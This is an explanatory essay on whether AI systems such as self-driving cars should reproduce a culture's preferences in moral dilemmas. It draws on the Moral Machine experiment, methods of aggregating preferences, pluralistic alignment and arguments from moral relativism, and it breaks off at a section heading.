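# Whether AI Should Match a Culture's Preferences in Moral Dilemmas

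## The Moral Machine experiment and its three groups of countries

Whether an AI system should match a culture's preferences in moral dilemmas is a question in machine ethics, the study of how automated systems ought to act when their actions affect people. The question arises because people in different parts of the world disagree about whom a machine should protect when it cannot protect everyone. An AI system could copy the preferences of the culture it serves, follow only the preferences that nearly all cultures share, or take its standard from law or moral theory instead. Much of the argument relies on data from the Moral Machine, an online survey about self-driving cars.

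The survey's format comes from the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the English philosopher Philippa Foot described in 1967. A runaway tram is heading for five people, and its driver can steer it onto another track, where it will kill one person instead. Philosophers vary the details to find out why killing one to save five seems acceptable in some settings and wrong in others.

### How the game worked

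A group at the MIT Media Lab launched the Moral Machine in June 2016 as an online game open to anyone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by more than two million people in 233 countries and territories.

Each dilemma consists of two pictures. The brakes of a self-driving car have failed, and the car will either stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The player is asked what the car should do and clicks on the preferred outcome. Each group has one to five members, whom the software draws from 20 characters, including a baby in a stroller, a homeless person, a doctor, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Everyone in the group that is hit is certain to die, and the car identifies each character without error, for example as a child or an executive.

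A session has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other 12 test six attributes twice each: species (humans or pets), number of lives, age, gender, physical fitness and social status. Three further attributes vary in the background of every dilemma: whether the car must swerve to spare a group, whether the group is inside the car or on the crossing, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. The software builds the two groups to isolate one attribute at a time. In a gender dilemma, it puts the same types of character in both groups, with women in one and men in the other. In a dilemma about numbers, it starts with two identical groups and adds characters to one.

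The six main attributes allow 1,421,927 different match-ups. The three background attributes, with two, three and three settings, multiply that figure by 18, giving 25,594,686 possible dilemmas. Each player could see only a tiny fraction of these, so the method depends on assigning dilemmas at random to a very large number of players.

Some of the labels are broader than the comparisons behind them. The published result for "higher status" compares only male and female executives with homeless people, because Awad and colleagues excluded doctors, pregnant women and criminals from that calculation. The result for law-abiding pedestrians comes only from dilemmas between two groups of pedestrians. The meaning of the answers also depends on how the experiment was run, since the players selected themselves and the game gave them no way to treat both groups alike. In *Life and death decisions of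 autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) attribute the apparent wish to treat lives unequally to that restriction.

### What the numbers measure

A dilemma preference is a tendency, measured over many forced choices, to spare one kind of individual or group rather than another. The Moral Machine team expressed each preference as an average marginal component effect (AMCE). This is the change in the probability that players spare a group when one attribute of the group changes, averaged over the scenario's other attributes.

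An example with invented figures makes this easier to follow. Suppose that the game contained only two kinds of age dilemma. With one person on each side, players spare the younger person 80 percent of the time and the older person 20 percent, a difference of 0.60. With three people on each side, they spare the younger group 70 percent of the time and the older group 30 percent, a difference of 0.40. If both kinds come up equally often, the AMCE for youth is the average of the two differences, 0.50. In general form:

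AMCE(young) = Σₓ [P(spared | young, x) − P(spared | old, x)] × P(x)

Here x is one combination of all the other attributes, such as "the car must swerve and the group is crossing on red", and P(x) is that combination's weight in the average.

The AMCE for age was 0.49. In every age dilemma in the main analysis, the player had to save either a younger group or an older one, so the two probabilities add up to 1. An AMCE of 0.49 means that players saved the younger group in about three of four such dilemmas (0.745 against 0.255). The young were saved nearly three times as often as the old, a larger gap than "49 percent more likely" suggests. At the low end of the scale, the AMCE for staying on course rather than swerving was 0.06, a split of 53 to 47.

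Two properties of the measure matter to anyone who wants to build it into a machine. First, it averages across people, so an AMCE of 0.50 could come from a population in which everyone leans moderately towards the young, or from one in which half the people always save the young and the other half choose at random. Second, its size depends on how the designers paired the groups. For most of the project, the game set men only against women and humans only against pets, never like against like. Awad and colleagues expected that adding like-against-like dilemmas, with equal weight, would halve the AMCEs for species, age, gender, fitness and status, leave the one for number of lives unchanged, and raise those for law, swerving and passengers. They left those dilemmas out because they thought the mixture would make the comparison of the nine attributes unfair, which is defensible. Still, the ranking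 of the preferences depends partly on the design, and by their own reckoning a different mixture would probably have put the number of lives first.

### Preferences in the pooled data

The table lists the nine preferences in order of strength across all players. The ranges beside them are rough because they come from the axes on which Awad and colleagues plotted each country's values.

| Preference, strongest first | Approximate range of country AMCEs |
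|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| The young over the old | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers | 0.25 to 0.45 |
| Higher over lower social status | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| The fit over the less fit | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| Women over men | 0 to 0.3 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0 to 0.09 |

Countries differ far more in the strength of these preferences than in their direction. Every country in the plots leans the same way on the first five, and is some distance from zero, but some countries are nearly indifferent on the last three.

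The random dilemmas also let researchers separately compare single characters with an ordinary adult. Players most often spared the baby in the stroller, followed by the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. A girl's chance of survival was 0.15 higher than an adult's, and a cat's was 0.16 lower. Players spared the criminal less often than the dog but more often than the cat.

Awad and colleagues also collected questionnaires from 492,921 players about their age, gender, income, education, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed the direction of any preference. For instance, both men and women favored sparing women over men, and women did so more strongly. When the team accounted for all six characteristics together, no single one shifted any preference by as much as 0.1. The preferences also kept the same direction when the team split the data by the order of the dilemmas,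 the side of the screen and the type of device. Players who opened the written description of a scenario showed somewhat stronger preferences than those who relied on the pictures.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 10,000 dilemmas of the same type to language models, computed nine AMCEs for each model, and measured alignment by the distance from the 2018 human averages. A single worldwide average is an odd target, though, if countries differ systematically.

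### The three moral clusters

To look for such differences, the team analysed the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. Sample sizes ranged from 101 to 448,125 people. The team computed the nine AMCEs for each country, then standardised each value by subtracting the average across countries and dividing by the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The resulting z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a country is above or below the average.

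Each country then had a profile of nine z-scores, and an algorithm grouped the profiles. It started with each country in its own group and repeatedly merged the two groups whose merger added least to the variation within groups. The result is a tree with single countries at the tips and all the countries together at the root. Its three large branches near the root are the moral clusters, which Awad and colleagues named Western, Eastern and Southern.

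The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries of Protestant, Catholic and Orthodox background. Within it, the Scandinavian and other Protestant countries form one sub-group and the English-speaking countries form another. Respondents in the Western cluster have a stronger preference for letting the car stay on course than those in the other two clusters.

The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, and Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Respondents there had a much weaker preference for sparing the young over the old, and people of higher status over people of lower status.

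The Southern cluster consists of the Latin American countries of Central and South America, France and its overseas territories, and some places once under French rule. It shows the strongest preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status, and unusually strong preferences for sparing women and the fit. Its preference for humans over pets is much weaker than in the other clusters. The three clusters barely differ in their weak preference for pedestrians over passengers and their moderate preference for people who cross legally.

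These contrasts are easy to misread because a z-score gives a country's position relative to other countries and doesn't show whether its people hold the preference at all. To use invented figures again, if the average country has an AMCE of 0.50 for sparing the young, with a standard deviation of 0.05, a country with an AMCE of 0.42 gets a z-score of −1.6. It appears far below zero on a chart, yet its people still save the younger group in 71 percent of dilemmas. Similarly, people in the Eastern cluster prefer to spare the young, but less strongly than people elsewhere.

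The experiment's public website can lead readers to the same mistake because it uses a different scale, on which the weakest of 117 countries is set to 0.00 and the strongest to 1.00. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) gives the scores of four countries. For sparing more lives, the United States has 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. For sparing the young, Mexico has 0.68, the United States 0.63, Japan 0.28 and China 0.10. Japan's zero means only that it ranks last for sparing more lives. Before this rescaling, even the lowest country values for that preference are near 0.4, which corresponds to saving the larger group about seven times in ten. An engineer who read the zero as indifference to the number of lives, and built a car for Japan on that basis, would misrepresent the preferences of people there.

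The clusters match established cultural zones better than random groupings do. The team compared them with the Inglehart-Welzel map, a standard scheme that sorts countries into cultural zones using surveys of values. When they cut the tree into nine groups, to match the map's nine zones, 59 percent of countries fell into a group where their own zone was the largest. That share was well above the results of 1,000 random groupings. Language does not seem to explain the pattern, because nearly the same clusters appeared among players who had used only the pictures. Awad and colleagues also point out that Spain fell into the Western cluster with Portugal and other European countries, not with Spanish-speaking Latin America.

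But 59 percent still leaves many countries that don't fit. The nine-group version puts Vietnam and Tunisia with the United States, Britain and Canada. It puts Brazil with Poland, Russia and Ukraine, and France with Morocco and the Czech Republic. The cluster names describe most of their members but aren't a reliable guide to any particular country. A company that wanted its cars to follow local opinion would learn more from a country's own nine values than from its cluster.

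### What goes with the differences

Awad and colleagues found that the differences between countries correlated with several other things known about those countries, which we would not expect if the differences were noise. They used rank correlations, which compare the order of countries on two scales and run from −1 to 1.

Across 87 countries, individualism, the degree to which a culture stresses the separate person over the family or group, correlated at 0.50 with the preference for saving more lives and at 0.43 with the preference for saving the young. The researchers interpreted this to mean that people in individualistic cultures give weight to each separate life, so the number of lives matters more to them, while people in collectivistic cultures learn to respect older members of the community. They considered this split a possible obstacle to any universal code for machines, since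 numbers and age are arguably the two preferences that policymakers most need to settle. The individualism index has its own weakness, because it rests largely on questionnaires that employees of one company, IBM, filled in around the world.

Attitudes to jaywalkers vary with the quality of a country's institutions. The team used the World Bank's rule-of-law indicator, which measures how far people trust and follow the rules of their society. Across 122 countries, it correlated at 0.30 with the preference for saving pedestrians who cross legally. An increase of one standard deviation in rule of law went with a rise of 3.4 percentage points in that preference. National income per person correlated with the preference at 0.34. The suggested explanation is that people who live where many break rules and few are punished see a pedestrian who crosses on red as less blameworthy. The preference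 for saving people of higher status also correlates with economic inequality, and the preference for saving women correlates with women's health and survival.

The team calculated how much each country's profile across all nine preferences differed from that of the United States, and compared this with a measure of cultural distance based on the World Values Survey, a long-running international questionnaire. The correlation over 72 countries was 0.49, so people in countries culturally closer to the United States tended to play the game more as Americans did. Geography alone does not explain this, since cultural distance remained a clear predictor in a regression on 65 countries that also included distance in kilometres. Together, the two distances explained only about 18 percent of the variation.

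These results are good evidence that people's answers in the game reflect real differences between the places where they played it. They are weaker evidence about what causes those differences, which the authors said they were not trying to identify. Correlations between 0.3 and 0.5 leave most of the differences between countries unexplained. Someone who knew only that a country was collectivistic, or that its courts worked badly, could make a slightly better guess about its people's answers, but would often be wrong.

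### What the authors thought the data were for

Awad and colleagues wrote that public preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy", but they asked manufacturers and policymakers to be "if not responsive, at least cognizant" of opinion in the countries they design for. They reasoned that people may refuse to buy self-driving cars, or to tolerate them on the road, if the cars' rules offend them, and that even perfect agreement among ethicists would then achieve nothing.

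Children are the main example. Germany's 2017 ethics code for automated driving forbids distinctions by age. "The Moral Machine experiment" did not call for changing that rule, but warned that a government which gives children no special status has to explain why, and should expect a backlash when a car sacrifices a child. Its supplementary material adds that the researchers did not endorse valuing some people above others or suggest that cars should discriminate on any of the grounds in the game.

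Awad and colleagues suggested that the three strongest preferences (for humans, for more lives and for the young) could serve as "building blocks" for discussion, even if policymakers end up rejecting them. They regarded the preferences for pedestrians and for staying on course as too weak to matter much for policy. They hoped the experiment would prompt governments to organise public consultations open to everyone, because a self-selected sample could not settle what a society wants.

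Other passages suggest the opposite. The supplement predicts an "uphill battle" for universal regulations and says that rules will have to account for differences between societies. In the paper's closing paragraph, the authors look forward to machines that "unerringly follow these moral preferences". In context, that phrase refers to what a community has decided is right or wrong, not to an average of clicks, so it need not contradict the earlier caution. But apart from calling for a global conversation and for consultations, the authors do not explain how a society would get from measured preferences to a decision that a machine should obey.

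Five of them returned to the subject in 2020 with *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues still considered surveys important for finding out what citizens expect of machines, but conceded that such surveys "raise numerous concerns". They also reported that preferences differ among the public, experts and citizens of different countries.

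## What it would mean for an AI to match a culture

Local matching is the view that an AI facing a moral dilemma should reproduce the preferences of the culture it serves. Anyone who holds this view has to choose a method for turning those preferences into a machine's decisions. Two self-driving cars using different methods could both match the same country's preferences and still kill different people in the same accident.

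### Majority, average or spread

Suppose that in some country 70 percent of people would spare a child rather than an elderly person, and 30 percent would do the opposite. A self-driving car could follow the majority in each case, always sparing the child. Or engineers could estimate how much weight each person gives to age, the number of people at risk and other factors, average those weights across the population, and have the car apply the averages in any accident. Or the car could reproduce the spread of answers, sparing the child in seven out of ten such accidents and the elderly person in the other three.

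The majority's answer can differ from the verdict reached by averaging people's weights. If two of three people favor the child by one point each on some scale of importance, and the third favors the elderly person by five points, the majority favors the child, but the average preference is one point in favor of the elderly person.

Researchers who work on language models have a vocabulary that partly fits these options. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a system pluralistic if it can represent a diverse set of human values, and they define three forms:

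- A model has steerable pluralism if its responses faithfully reflect whatever perspective someone specifies, such as a culture, a school of thought or a single value.
- A model has distributional pluralism, relative to a population, if it is as likely to give each response as that population is.
- A model has Overton pluralism if it presents all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time.

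Reproducing the spread of a culture's answers is called distributional pluralism. Giving the majority's answer and applying average weights are both ways of steering a model towards a culture. But Sorensen and colleagues point out that an ethical framework may allow only one faithful answer to a hard case, while a population may disagree about it, so "steer towards Japan" is an incomplete instruction. Overton pluralism lays out the answers without choosing one, so it doesn't correspond to any of the three methods.

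It is also hard to tell from a system's answers how it weighs competing values. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested language models on decisions that organizations make. In one domain, models produced similarly accurate outputs even though they differed greatly in how well they followed an organization's values. An AI could therefore agree with a culture on every dilemma in a test set for reasons that people there would reject, and then disagree with them on a new kind of dilemma.

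### From clicks to decisions

According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Awad described the Moral Machine's purpose as purely descriptive. Yet he, Dsouza and Iyad Rahwan also helped design a system that uses Moral Machine data to make decisions. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017), which presents the system, argues that machines can settle dilemmas by combining people's opinions, even though ethicists can't agree on the principles. The designers intended the system for cases where every technical way of avoiding an accident has failed and the law gives no answer.

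The system starts from 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 Moral Machine players. It describes each possible outcome by 23 numbers: how many of each of the 20 characters are involved, how many characters there are in total, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. It then fits a model to each player. The model assumes that a player gives every outcome a score, which is a weighted sum of the 23 numbers plus some random noise. If β is the player's list of weights, and x and z are two outcomes, then

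P(player chooses x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns a gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50 percent, and a gap of 1 gives 84 percent. The system searches for the weights that make the player's actual choices most probable.

Next, it averages the 1.3 million lists of weights into one. When a car meets a dilemma, it scores each available outcome with the average weights and picks the highest-scoring one. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that this shortcut gives an acceptable winner under a wide range of voting rules. The rules need only treat all voters alike, treat all options alike, and never turn a winner into a loser because it gained support. But the proof concerns a vote among imaginary voters generated from the averaged model, not among the people who played the game.

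To check how much the averaging loses, the team compared the system's choices on 3,000 test dilemmas with the results of a vote among the individual models. They drew models at random, had each rank the options, and applied a Borda count, in which an option earns one point for every option ranked below it. The two methods agreed in 98.2 percent of cases with two options and 95.1 percent with ten. With two options, a Borda count is a majority vote, so on these data average weights almost always give the majority's answer.

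The 98.2 percent doesn't show that the models describe the players well. Players made about 14 choices each, which is very little information for estimating 23 weights. In a simulation with only 10 features, the system found the right winner 84.3 percent of the time after 30 choices per voter and 92.4 percent after 100. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and pointed to later work that eases it by assuming that all voters' weights come from a common distribution, so every player's choices help estimate everyone else's weights. They also produced a single worldwide average. Local matching would require running the method separately for each country, which the method allows.

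### What happens to minorities

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examined how averaging affects people who disagree with the majority. They imagined a population of two groups, each with members who agree with one another, and drew each group's weights as an arrow. The groups disagree more often as the angle between the arrows widens, from half of all cases at 90 degrees to five out of six at 150 degrees. The averaged arrow lies between the two, but closer to the majority's than the group sizes would suggest.

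The table applies their geometry to a minority of 30 percent. It gives the share of disputed cases in which the minority gets its way.

| Method of matching | Groups at 90 degrees | Groups at 150 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's answer in each case | 0% | 0% |
| Average weights | 26% | 13% |
| Spread of answers | 30% | 30% |

Averaging therefore gives a minority the least influence when it disagrees most with the majority. This calculation assumes that everyone reports their weights honestly. If people report strategically, the majority can always exaggerate its weights enough to pull the average back to its own position. Feffer and colleagues showed that whenever the two groups' reports reach a stable point, where neither group gains by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. People who played an online game had little reason to exaggerate, but they would have a reason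 if their government announced that it would use the next survey to program the country's cars.

Random dictatorship gives the minority its full 30 percent. The system draws one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying, because the system follows whatever the person drawn has reported. Economists have called the method unattractive because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn. A manufacturer would also have to decide how often to draw, since a single draw for the whole fleet would impose one person's views on the country, while a new draw for each accident would reproduce the spread of answers over time.

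### Voting on principles

A later system uses Moral Machine answers to weight several ethical principles. Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, counted how often the choices of each of 51,122 respondents who had completed all 13 dilemmas fitted each of six principles. Three of the principles are to save the most living beings, the most human lives or the most years of human life. Two favor pedestrians over the car's passengers, and one of those also requires the car not to swerve when sacrificing the passengers is impossible. The last protects people who are crossing legally.

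The results determined how many of the 100 seats in an imaginary parliament went to each principle. In the researchers' version of Borda voting, every delegate gives each option a score of 1, 0 or −1, with 0 used when the delegate's principle has no clear implication. They compared this with a majority vote and with "my favorite theory", a rule that lets the largest bloc decide alone.

Borda voting seemed to respect more principles on average, but Kuilman and colleagues warned against concluding that it was better. The number of principles respected varied widely between dilemmas, and the results depended on how the team coded the principles. They left out gender, fitness and social status because the ethical theories behind the principles don't distinguish people on those grounds. Their parliament therefore can't reproduce a culture's preference for sparing women or executives, whereas Noothigattu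 and colleagues' system can.

Before counting any votes, each team had in effect decided which parts of public opinion a machine could copy. This supports the argument in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) that choosing whom to ask, how to measure their views and how to combine them is itself a moral decision.

### Why an AMCE is not a decision weight

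An AMCE measures how much an attribute changes the probability of being spared, but a decision weight has to set how much of one thing is worth giving up for another. A country's nine AMCEs therefore aren't a direct substitute for the car's decision weights, though using them and skipping the voter models may seem simpler.

A car programmed with only the AMCE for age could not distinguish between two countries that disagree about how many elderly people to sacrifice for a child. Suppose everybody in both countries would spare one child over one elderly person, but nobody in the first would sacrifice two elderly people for one child, while everybody in the second would sacrifice as many as four. Both countries would have an AMCE of 1 for age, because the Moral Machine's age dilemmas put equal numbers of people on each side.

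The real figures have the same limitation. Country AMCEs for saving more lives and for saving the young cover about the same range. If engineers treated them as weights, the choice between two elderly people and one child would look like a near tie in much of the world. But in the dilemmas behind those two figures, people never had to choose between saving the young and saving more lives. Noothigattu and colleagues made a related point about a system for allocating kidneys. If people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, that doesn't make the young patient nine times as valuable to society.

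The paper's own weights do contain rough rates of exchange between attributes, because they were fitted to all of a player's choices, including random dilemmas in which several attributes conflict.

### Two elderly pedestrians or one child

Small differences in weights can reverse a decision. In this example, a car's brakes have failed, and it can spare either two elderly pedestrians or one child. All three are crossing legally, and for now the car ignores whether it has to swerve. Sparing a group earns points for each person in it, plus extra points for each child. The weights below are invented to imitate some of the contrasts between the three moral clusters, not estimated from the data.

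| Invented weights | Points per person | Extra points per child | Sparing the two elderly people | Sparing the child | The car spares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern-type | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | the child |
| Western-type | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | the two |
| Eastern-type | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.0 | the two |

A car spares the child whenever the extra points for a child exceed the points for one more person. The Western-type and Eastern-type weights differ in both columns but lead to the same decision. Raising the Western-type extra for a child from 0.8 to 1.1 would reverse that car's decision. With three elderly pedestrians, the Southern-type car would also spare the elderly group, by 3.0 points to 2.4.

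A car that always chooses the option with the higher score turns a moderate difference of opinion into opposite rules. The contrast is smaller if the car instead reproduces the spread of answers in each population. If each population divides as the formula of Noothigattu and colleagues would predict from these scores, the car would spare the child in about 66 percent of such accidents with the Southern-type weights, 42 percent with the Western-type and 34 percent with the Eastern-type.

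A rule that uses numbers alone spares the two elderly people everywhere. A rule that ignores both age and number doesn't settle the choice, so the car needs another way to decide, such as a lottery or an instruction to stay in its lane. With the lane instruction, whether the child survives depends on which side of the road the child is on.

Designers who apply the same rule everywhere still have to choose the rule. For their principle of saving the most years of life, Kuilman and colleagues assume that children are 10, elderly people are 60 and everyone lives to 85. The child then has 75 years left and the two elderly people have 50 between them, so the car would spare the child in every country.

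### Which group counts as the culture

All these methods need a reference group, the set of people whose preferences the machine is supposed to match. Sorensen and colleagues point out that general-purpose chatbots have no obvious reference group. There are several candidates, and each has problems.

A moral cluster is too coarse a group for an AI to match. The Eastern cluster includes both Islamic countries and countries with a Confucian heritage. These countries have similar preferences on nine questions about traffic accidents, but that doesn't justify giving people in Riyadh and Tokyo the same advice about marriage, inheritance or the care of a dying parent. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering a model towards broad groups risks stereotyping the people in them.

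Language is often a chatbot's only clue to a user's culture, but it is an unreliable one. France belongs to the Southern cluster and Canada to the Western, so a model that matched all French speakers to France could misjudge those in Montreal. Spanish has the same problem, since Spain is in the Western cluster and much of Latin America is in the Southern.

Countries are more precise, but their borders are sharp where opinion may change gradually. If cars used the invented weights above for the cluster of the country they were in, a car driving from France into Spain would switch at the border from sparing the child to sparing the two elderly people. Countries also contain minorities, and a single national setting would overrule them in most disputes.

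At the other extreme, an AI could match the individual user. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes both cultural alignment and personalization as steerable pluralism, but the two can require opposite answers. If a Japanese user disagrees with most Japanese people about a dilemma, an assistant can't match both the user and the culture.

For cars, the user is usually a passenger, and the people at risk include others who never chose the car. Kuilman and colleagues ask whether the values of passengers or of bystanders should take precedence. A visitor from a Southern-cluster country might take a self-driving taxi in Tokyo. If the taxi adopts the passenger's preferences, pedestrians face a different risk each time a taxi picks up a new customer. If it follows the place of use, the passenger has to accept local preferences, much as visiting drivers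 have to accept local traffic law. The place of use seems more workable for cars, since everyone on the same road would at least face the same rule.

Some anthropologists would object to the whole exercise. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, argues that values emerge through social practice and are not properties that researchers can extract from behavior. She borrows an example from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who studied cockfights in Bali. Men there made large bets that looked irrational to an outsider but were about loyalty and saving face. A record of the bets alone would not show these motives, and a record of clicks in an online game may leave out just as much.

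The clicks are still informative despite her objection, since they vary with independent measures of cultural distance. But her objection means that a machine reproducing a country's answers perfectly would match what its people chose in a game, which is only part of their culture.

### Acting and advising

Overton pluralism, which presents a range of reasonable views, can't guide a self-driving car whose brakes have failed, because the car has to take a single action. Distributional pluralism is possible but awkward, because two identical accidents could end differently. Sorensen and colleagues consider such randomness undesirable where a system's behavior needs tight control. They suggest using distributional pluralism to model what drivers on a road might do, which is a different task from deciding what a car should do.

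A language model that gives advice has more options because the user still makes the decision. If someone asks whether doctors should favor younger patients when a treatment is scarce, the model can explain why many people say yes, why others object, and how opinion differs between countries. Sorensen and colleagues name advice as a main application of Overton pluralism because seeing several judgments encourages people to deliberate. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for training a single small model to give several perspectives, whereas an earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another to summarize them.

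A model that lays out several views may present a fringe opinion as equal to a well-supported one if developers define the range of reasonable answers badly. Sorensen and colleagues suggest reporting how much support each answer has, though they note that language models struggled to do this. Advice can also influence people more than they realize. The same paper cites evidence that models often give moral advice confidently but inconsistently, and that this advice affects users' later judgments.

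The distinction depends on what a system does in practice, so the same language model can fall on either side of it. If the model ranks patients for a hospital and the staff routinely follow the ranking, its advice works much like an action. The patients are then in the same position as the pedestrians, because someone else's choice of reference group affects whether they live.

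## The case for matching the local culture

Defenders of matching the local culture rely mainly on two arguments. The first is that if moral relativism is true, an AI makes a moral mistake when it applies one group's moral framework to another group. The second, a practical one, is that people won't use machines whose ethics they reject, so those machines can't help them. A shorter argument appeals to humility and doesn't depend on relativism or on predicting what people will buy. Some defenders also appeal to a people's right to govern itself, or to the Western skew of current AI models.

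### Three claims called relativism

People use the term "moral relativism" for three different claims, which are easy to run together.

- The descriptive claim is that societies disagree deeply about morality, and that these disagreements matter more than whatever the societies agree on.
- The metaethical claim is that moral judgments are true or false only relative to the framework of a group or person. This is what "moral relativism" means below.
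- The normative claim is about how to treat people who disagree with us. Wong (1998), in *Moral relativism*, defines it as the doctrine that it is wrong to judge or interfere with the moral practices of people who have adopted a different morality.

Someone can accept the descriptive claim that societies disagree about morality but reject the metaethical claim that moral truth is relative, since one of the societies may be mistaken. Someone can also think moral truth is relative and still see nothing wrong with interfering in other societies.

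The Moral Machine data directly test only the descriptive claim, and they support it only in part, since countries differ mainly in how strong their preferences are. Some of these differences may not be moral disagreements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), critics of the descriptive claim argue that people with the same values often act differently because their circumstances differ or because they disagree about the facts. Attitudes to jaywalkers could be an example, since people in law-abiding countries might well be more forgiving if they lived where hardly anyone obeys the signals.

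### Harman and Wong on moral truth

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman was one of relativism's best-known defenders. In *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978), he compares moral judgments with judgments of height. George may be tall for a man but not for a basketball player, and it makes no sense to ask whether he is tall without some comparison in mind. In the same way, Harman argues, an act can be wrong in relation to one morality but not another.

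Harman's argument has two assumptions. The first is that a moral demand applies to a person only if they accept it, or fail to accept it only because they don't know the facts, haven't thought something through, or have a mental defect such as confusion. Harman defends this by contrasting morality with law. A law applies to everyone in a territory, even those with no good reason to obey it, whereas a moral demand gives a person a compelling reason to act, so the person must be able to come to accept it by reasoning well.

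The second assumption is that people can reject a demand that applies to others without making any such mistake, and without the difference coming from a deeper demand that both sides accept. Harman's example is cruelty to animals. Middle-class Americans accept a demand not to make animals suffer needlessly. Relying on a study by the philosopher Richard Brandt, Harman thought that a typical Hopi did not accept as strong a demand, and that ignorance or irrationality did not explain this. If both assumptions are true, different people can be subject to different moral demands "all the way down".

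The condition about deeper demands excludes mere differences in custom. People should drive on the left in England and on the right in France, but both duties follow from the same principle, that people should drive on the side local law and custom require. A self-driving car that changes sides after crossing the Channel is adapting to local practice, and one can approve of that without being a relativist.

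David Wong defends a more moderate relativism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that morality exists to promote cooperation and help individuals flourish, and that human nature limits which moralities can do this. For instance, because most people are somewhat self-interested, any adequate morality has to value returning good for good. But these limits allow more than one true morality. The true moralities often share values, such as individual rights and the general welfare, but prioritize them differently.

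Wong's version fits the Moral Machine data better than the view that cultures have nothing in common. On his view, two countries that both care about saving more lives and saving the young could disagree about whether to save one child or two elderly people without either being wrong. Programming a car to follow the first country's ranking in the second would then be a moral mistake, even if its designers had reasoned well from their own values.

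### From relativism to a programmed car

To reach local matching from here, a relativist has to add several premises. A full version of the argument might be:

1. Whether a car should spare one child or two elderly people depends on a group's moral framework, and no single framework is correct for everyone.
2. An AI has no framework of its own, so it has to apply somebody else's.
3. When an AI's decisions affect a group, the correct framework is that group's own.
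4. The group's dilemma preferences show what its framework requires.
5. Therefore, the AI should reproduce those preferences.

Relativism supports only the first premise, but the second is plausible for current systems. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, argues that the ethics built into today's AI is an extension of its designers' ethics, and sometimes of its users'. If so, a car with no local setting follows its designers' moral beliefs and therefore isn't neutral.

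The claim that a group's own framework governs any decision affecting it is harder to defend. Relativists disagree about whether we should judge people by our own standards or by theirs. Harman calls it a misuse of language to judge an agent by a morality that the agent doesn't accept. A self-driving car doesn't accept any morality, so the agent here is presumably the company that programs it. If an American company sells cars in Japan, then on Harman's account the moral demands on that company are the ones that its own people accept, or would accept if they reasoned well. This kind of relativism seems to imply that the company should follow its own conscience rather than match the local culture.

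A relativist can reply that the company has joined the local group. In other work, Harman argues that people's moral reasons come from implicit agreements among them. A company that sells cars in Japan and uses the country's roads and courts has arguably entered such an agreement. I think this is the most promising way to defend the premise, but it changes what the company is obligated to do.

The company has clearly agreed to obey Japanese traffic law, and probably to take reasonable care of people on the road, but hardly to reproduce the averages from an online game that most people in Japan have never played. Another difficulty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that an agreement may have no moral authority over the weaker side if it was reached while a few members of a society held great power over the rest.

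### Why a framework is not a set of answers

A group's preferences in dilemmas may not reveal its moral framework, because a framework includes fundamental standards and people can misjudge what their own standards imply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a relativist who wants to allow for moral mistakes can say that the moral truth for a society is whatever its fundamental standards would warrant, even if most of its members believe otherwise.

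Germany's ethics code for automated driving forbids distinctions by age, yet players in every country, Germany included, tended to save the young. If equal respect for each life is fundamental to German morality, then by German standards the code is right and the players are wrong. If special protection for children is more fundamental, the code may be wrong. The AMCE for age can't settle which principle is more fundamental, because it measures only what players chose, not how their choices fit with their other beliefs.

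The same distinction lets relativists explain reform. Before the American Civil War, opponents of slavery could argue from values that their fellow citizens already held, and part of the later change came from people accepting what those values implied. An AI that matched majority opinion in 1850 would have supported slavery, even though many Americans had grounds within their own morality to condemn it. Any theory that equates a group's morality with what most of its members currently think has trouble accounting for dissidents.

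The relativist's best answer is to define the framework more carefully, as the standards that reasonable and well-informed members of the society would accept. This explains how a majority can be wrong, but it raises the question of why only members count, since reasonable and well-informed outsiders might have something to contribute. It also makes surveys weaker evidence of a society's morality. Harman denies that accepting a demand automatically makes it rational to accept. A developer who took this answer seriously would treat a country's AMCEs as evidence about its morality, to be weighed with its laws, its public arguments and the objections of its minorities.

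### Relativism and tolerance

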